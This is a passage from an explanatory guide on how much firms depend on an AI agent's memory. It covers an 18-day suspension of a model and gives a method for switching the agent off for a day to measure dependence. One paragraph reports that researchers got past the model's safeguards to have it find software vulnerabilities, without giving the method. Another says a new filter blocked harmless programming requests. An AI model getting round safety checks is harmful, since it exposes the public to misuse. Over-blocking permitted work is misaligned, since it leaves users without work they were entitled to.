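| :--- | :--- |
| Can a person read, correct and delete what the agent remembers? | Yes for notes, but not for the transcript of a single thread |
| Can the team export the memory in a readable form? | It can copy the notes by hand, but Anthropic's standard exports leave them out |
| Could another model use it tomorrow? | It could use the text, but someone would have to rebuild the logins and routines |
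| Does the work continue if the agent is off? | Unknown until the firm tries it |
| Are the most valuable instructions in the firm's own repository? | Only if someone has put them there |

Activant Capital's *The Memory Moat* describes a technical way that a firm could change its AI agent and keep the record of what the agent learned. Some companies now sell a "memory layer", a program that sits between the model and a database the customer already owns. It picks out what is worth keeping from each exchange and stores it in that database. Activant is an investment firm, so it has an interest in which of these products succeed. A firm that buys a memory layer also depends on another supplier, although it would still have its database if that supplier closed.

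A 200-person firm probably just needs someone to write things down, the step where documentation has usually failed. The agent could help by comparing its new notes with the firm's handbook each Friday and proposing any missing rules as changes for a named person to approve. The handbook would have the full rule and its reason, so the agent's note would only need to give the rule's location. Employees would still have to read the proposals, but reading two paragraphs is much less work than writing them.

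### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Customers can lose access to a model for reasons that neither they nor the vendor chose. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order to cut off access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day but kept its other models running.

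The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after an absence of about 18 days.

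According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Customers didn't get quite the same product back. The new filter blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passed those to an older model, Opus 4.8. Team plan customers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, and after that they had to use credits. A firm that had built its work around Fable 5 in those first three days would have needed to test it again and check the cost.

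Claude Tag, which launched on 23 June during the suspension, wasn't affected because it ran on Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not report that any customer lost saved data. The episode is therefore evidence that a model can become unavailable within hours, but weaker evidence that a firm could lose a whole agent along with its notes. Had the order covered all of Anthropic's models, Claude Tag would have stopped answering, and a firm whose refund rules existed only in its notes would have needed a copy. A cancelled subscription, an unpaid invoice or a vendor's decision to drop the product could have the same effect.

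A second vendor's model could draft replies on its first morning, but it would need the firm's rules to get them right.

### Switching the agent off for a day

A firm can find out how much it depends on its agent by turning it off for one working day. The owner should pick a day away from the month-end close, warn the staff, and arrange for someone to do any routine that clinics rely on. In Claude Tag, the owner should use the off setting and leave the Slack app installed.

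A single day won't reveal everything, because people will put off questions until tomorrow and a monthly routine may not come up. The firm should therefore also list 60 routine questions and check who can answer them without the agent. This measures the firm's effective context, meaning the working knowledge that someone can bring to a decision, wherever it is stored.

Most of the questions should come from the channels. Someone other than the agent's owner could pick 45 at random from the questions staff asked the agent over the past three months, leaving out requests to do work, such as summarising a thread. The other 15 should ask for reasons, because staff rarely ask for them until a decision depends on them. The finance head, the support lead and a senior programmer write down the correct answers beforehand, without the agent's help, and mark any question they can't settle.

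On the day itself:

1. Twelve employees answer 15 questions each from memory, so that three people try every question. The three should be people who might really have to answer it, including the obvious expert.
2. An employee who doesn't know the answer gets ten minutes to find it in the firm's documents, tickets, code or old messages.
3. The next morning, someone puts the same 60 questions to the agent.

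With four minutes for each answer from memory, this takes each person an hour, plus the searches. The answers might come out like this:

| | Someone finds it in the records | Nobody finds it in the records |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| **At least one person knows it** | 21 | 14 |
| **Nobody knows it** | 13 | 12 |

Staff can answer 35 of the questions, the records contain findable answers to 34, and 12 can't be answered from either source. In the follow-up, the agent gets nine of those 12 right. The firm depends on the agent only for those nine answers, and somebody should write them into the handbook that week, with the reasons. For the other three, the agent either says it doesn't know or gives a plausible wrong answer. The firm had already lost that knowledge, and an employee who trusted the agent might not have found out.

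The 14 questions that only people can answer pose a different risk. If, for nine of them, only one of the three people knew the answer, and that person was usually the support lead, her resignation would harm the firm more than a day without the agent would. The remedy is for her to explain those cases to a colleague and write down what she can put into words.

It is mostly fine that the 13 answers exist only in the records. Nobody needs to memorise the steps for closing the month's accounts if a new bookkeeper can find them in ten minutes. Wrong answers should be counted separately, because an employee who confidently gives the old $500 refund limit is a bigger problem than one who looks up the current limit.

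The firm shouldn't conclude much from small changes between tests. Nine questions out of 60 is 15%, but with so few questions the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 26%. A rise to 11 on the next test could easily be chance, while a rise to 20 probably isn't. Each test also needs new questions, since staff will remember the old ones.

The result doesn't prove that the agent made anyone forget, because the example firm lost track of why clinics get 30 days before it had an agent. To learn whether the agent makes a difference, a firm would have to run the test before adding the agent, or compare a team that uses it with one that doesn't yet. A firm that already uses an agent everywhere can do neither, but it can still fill the gaps the test finds.
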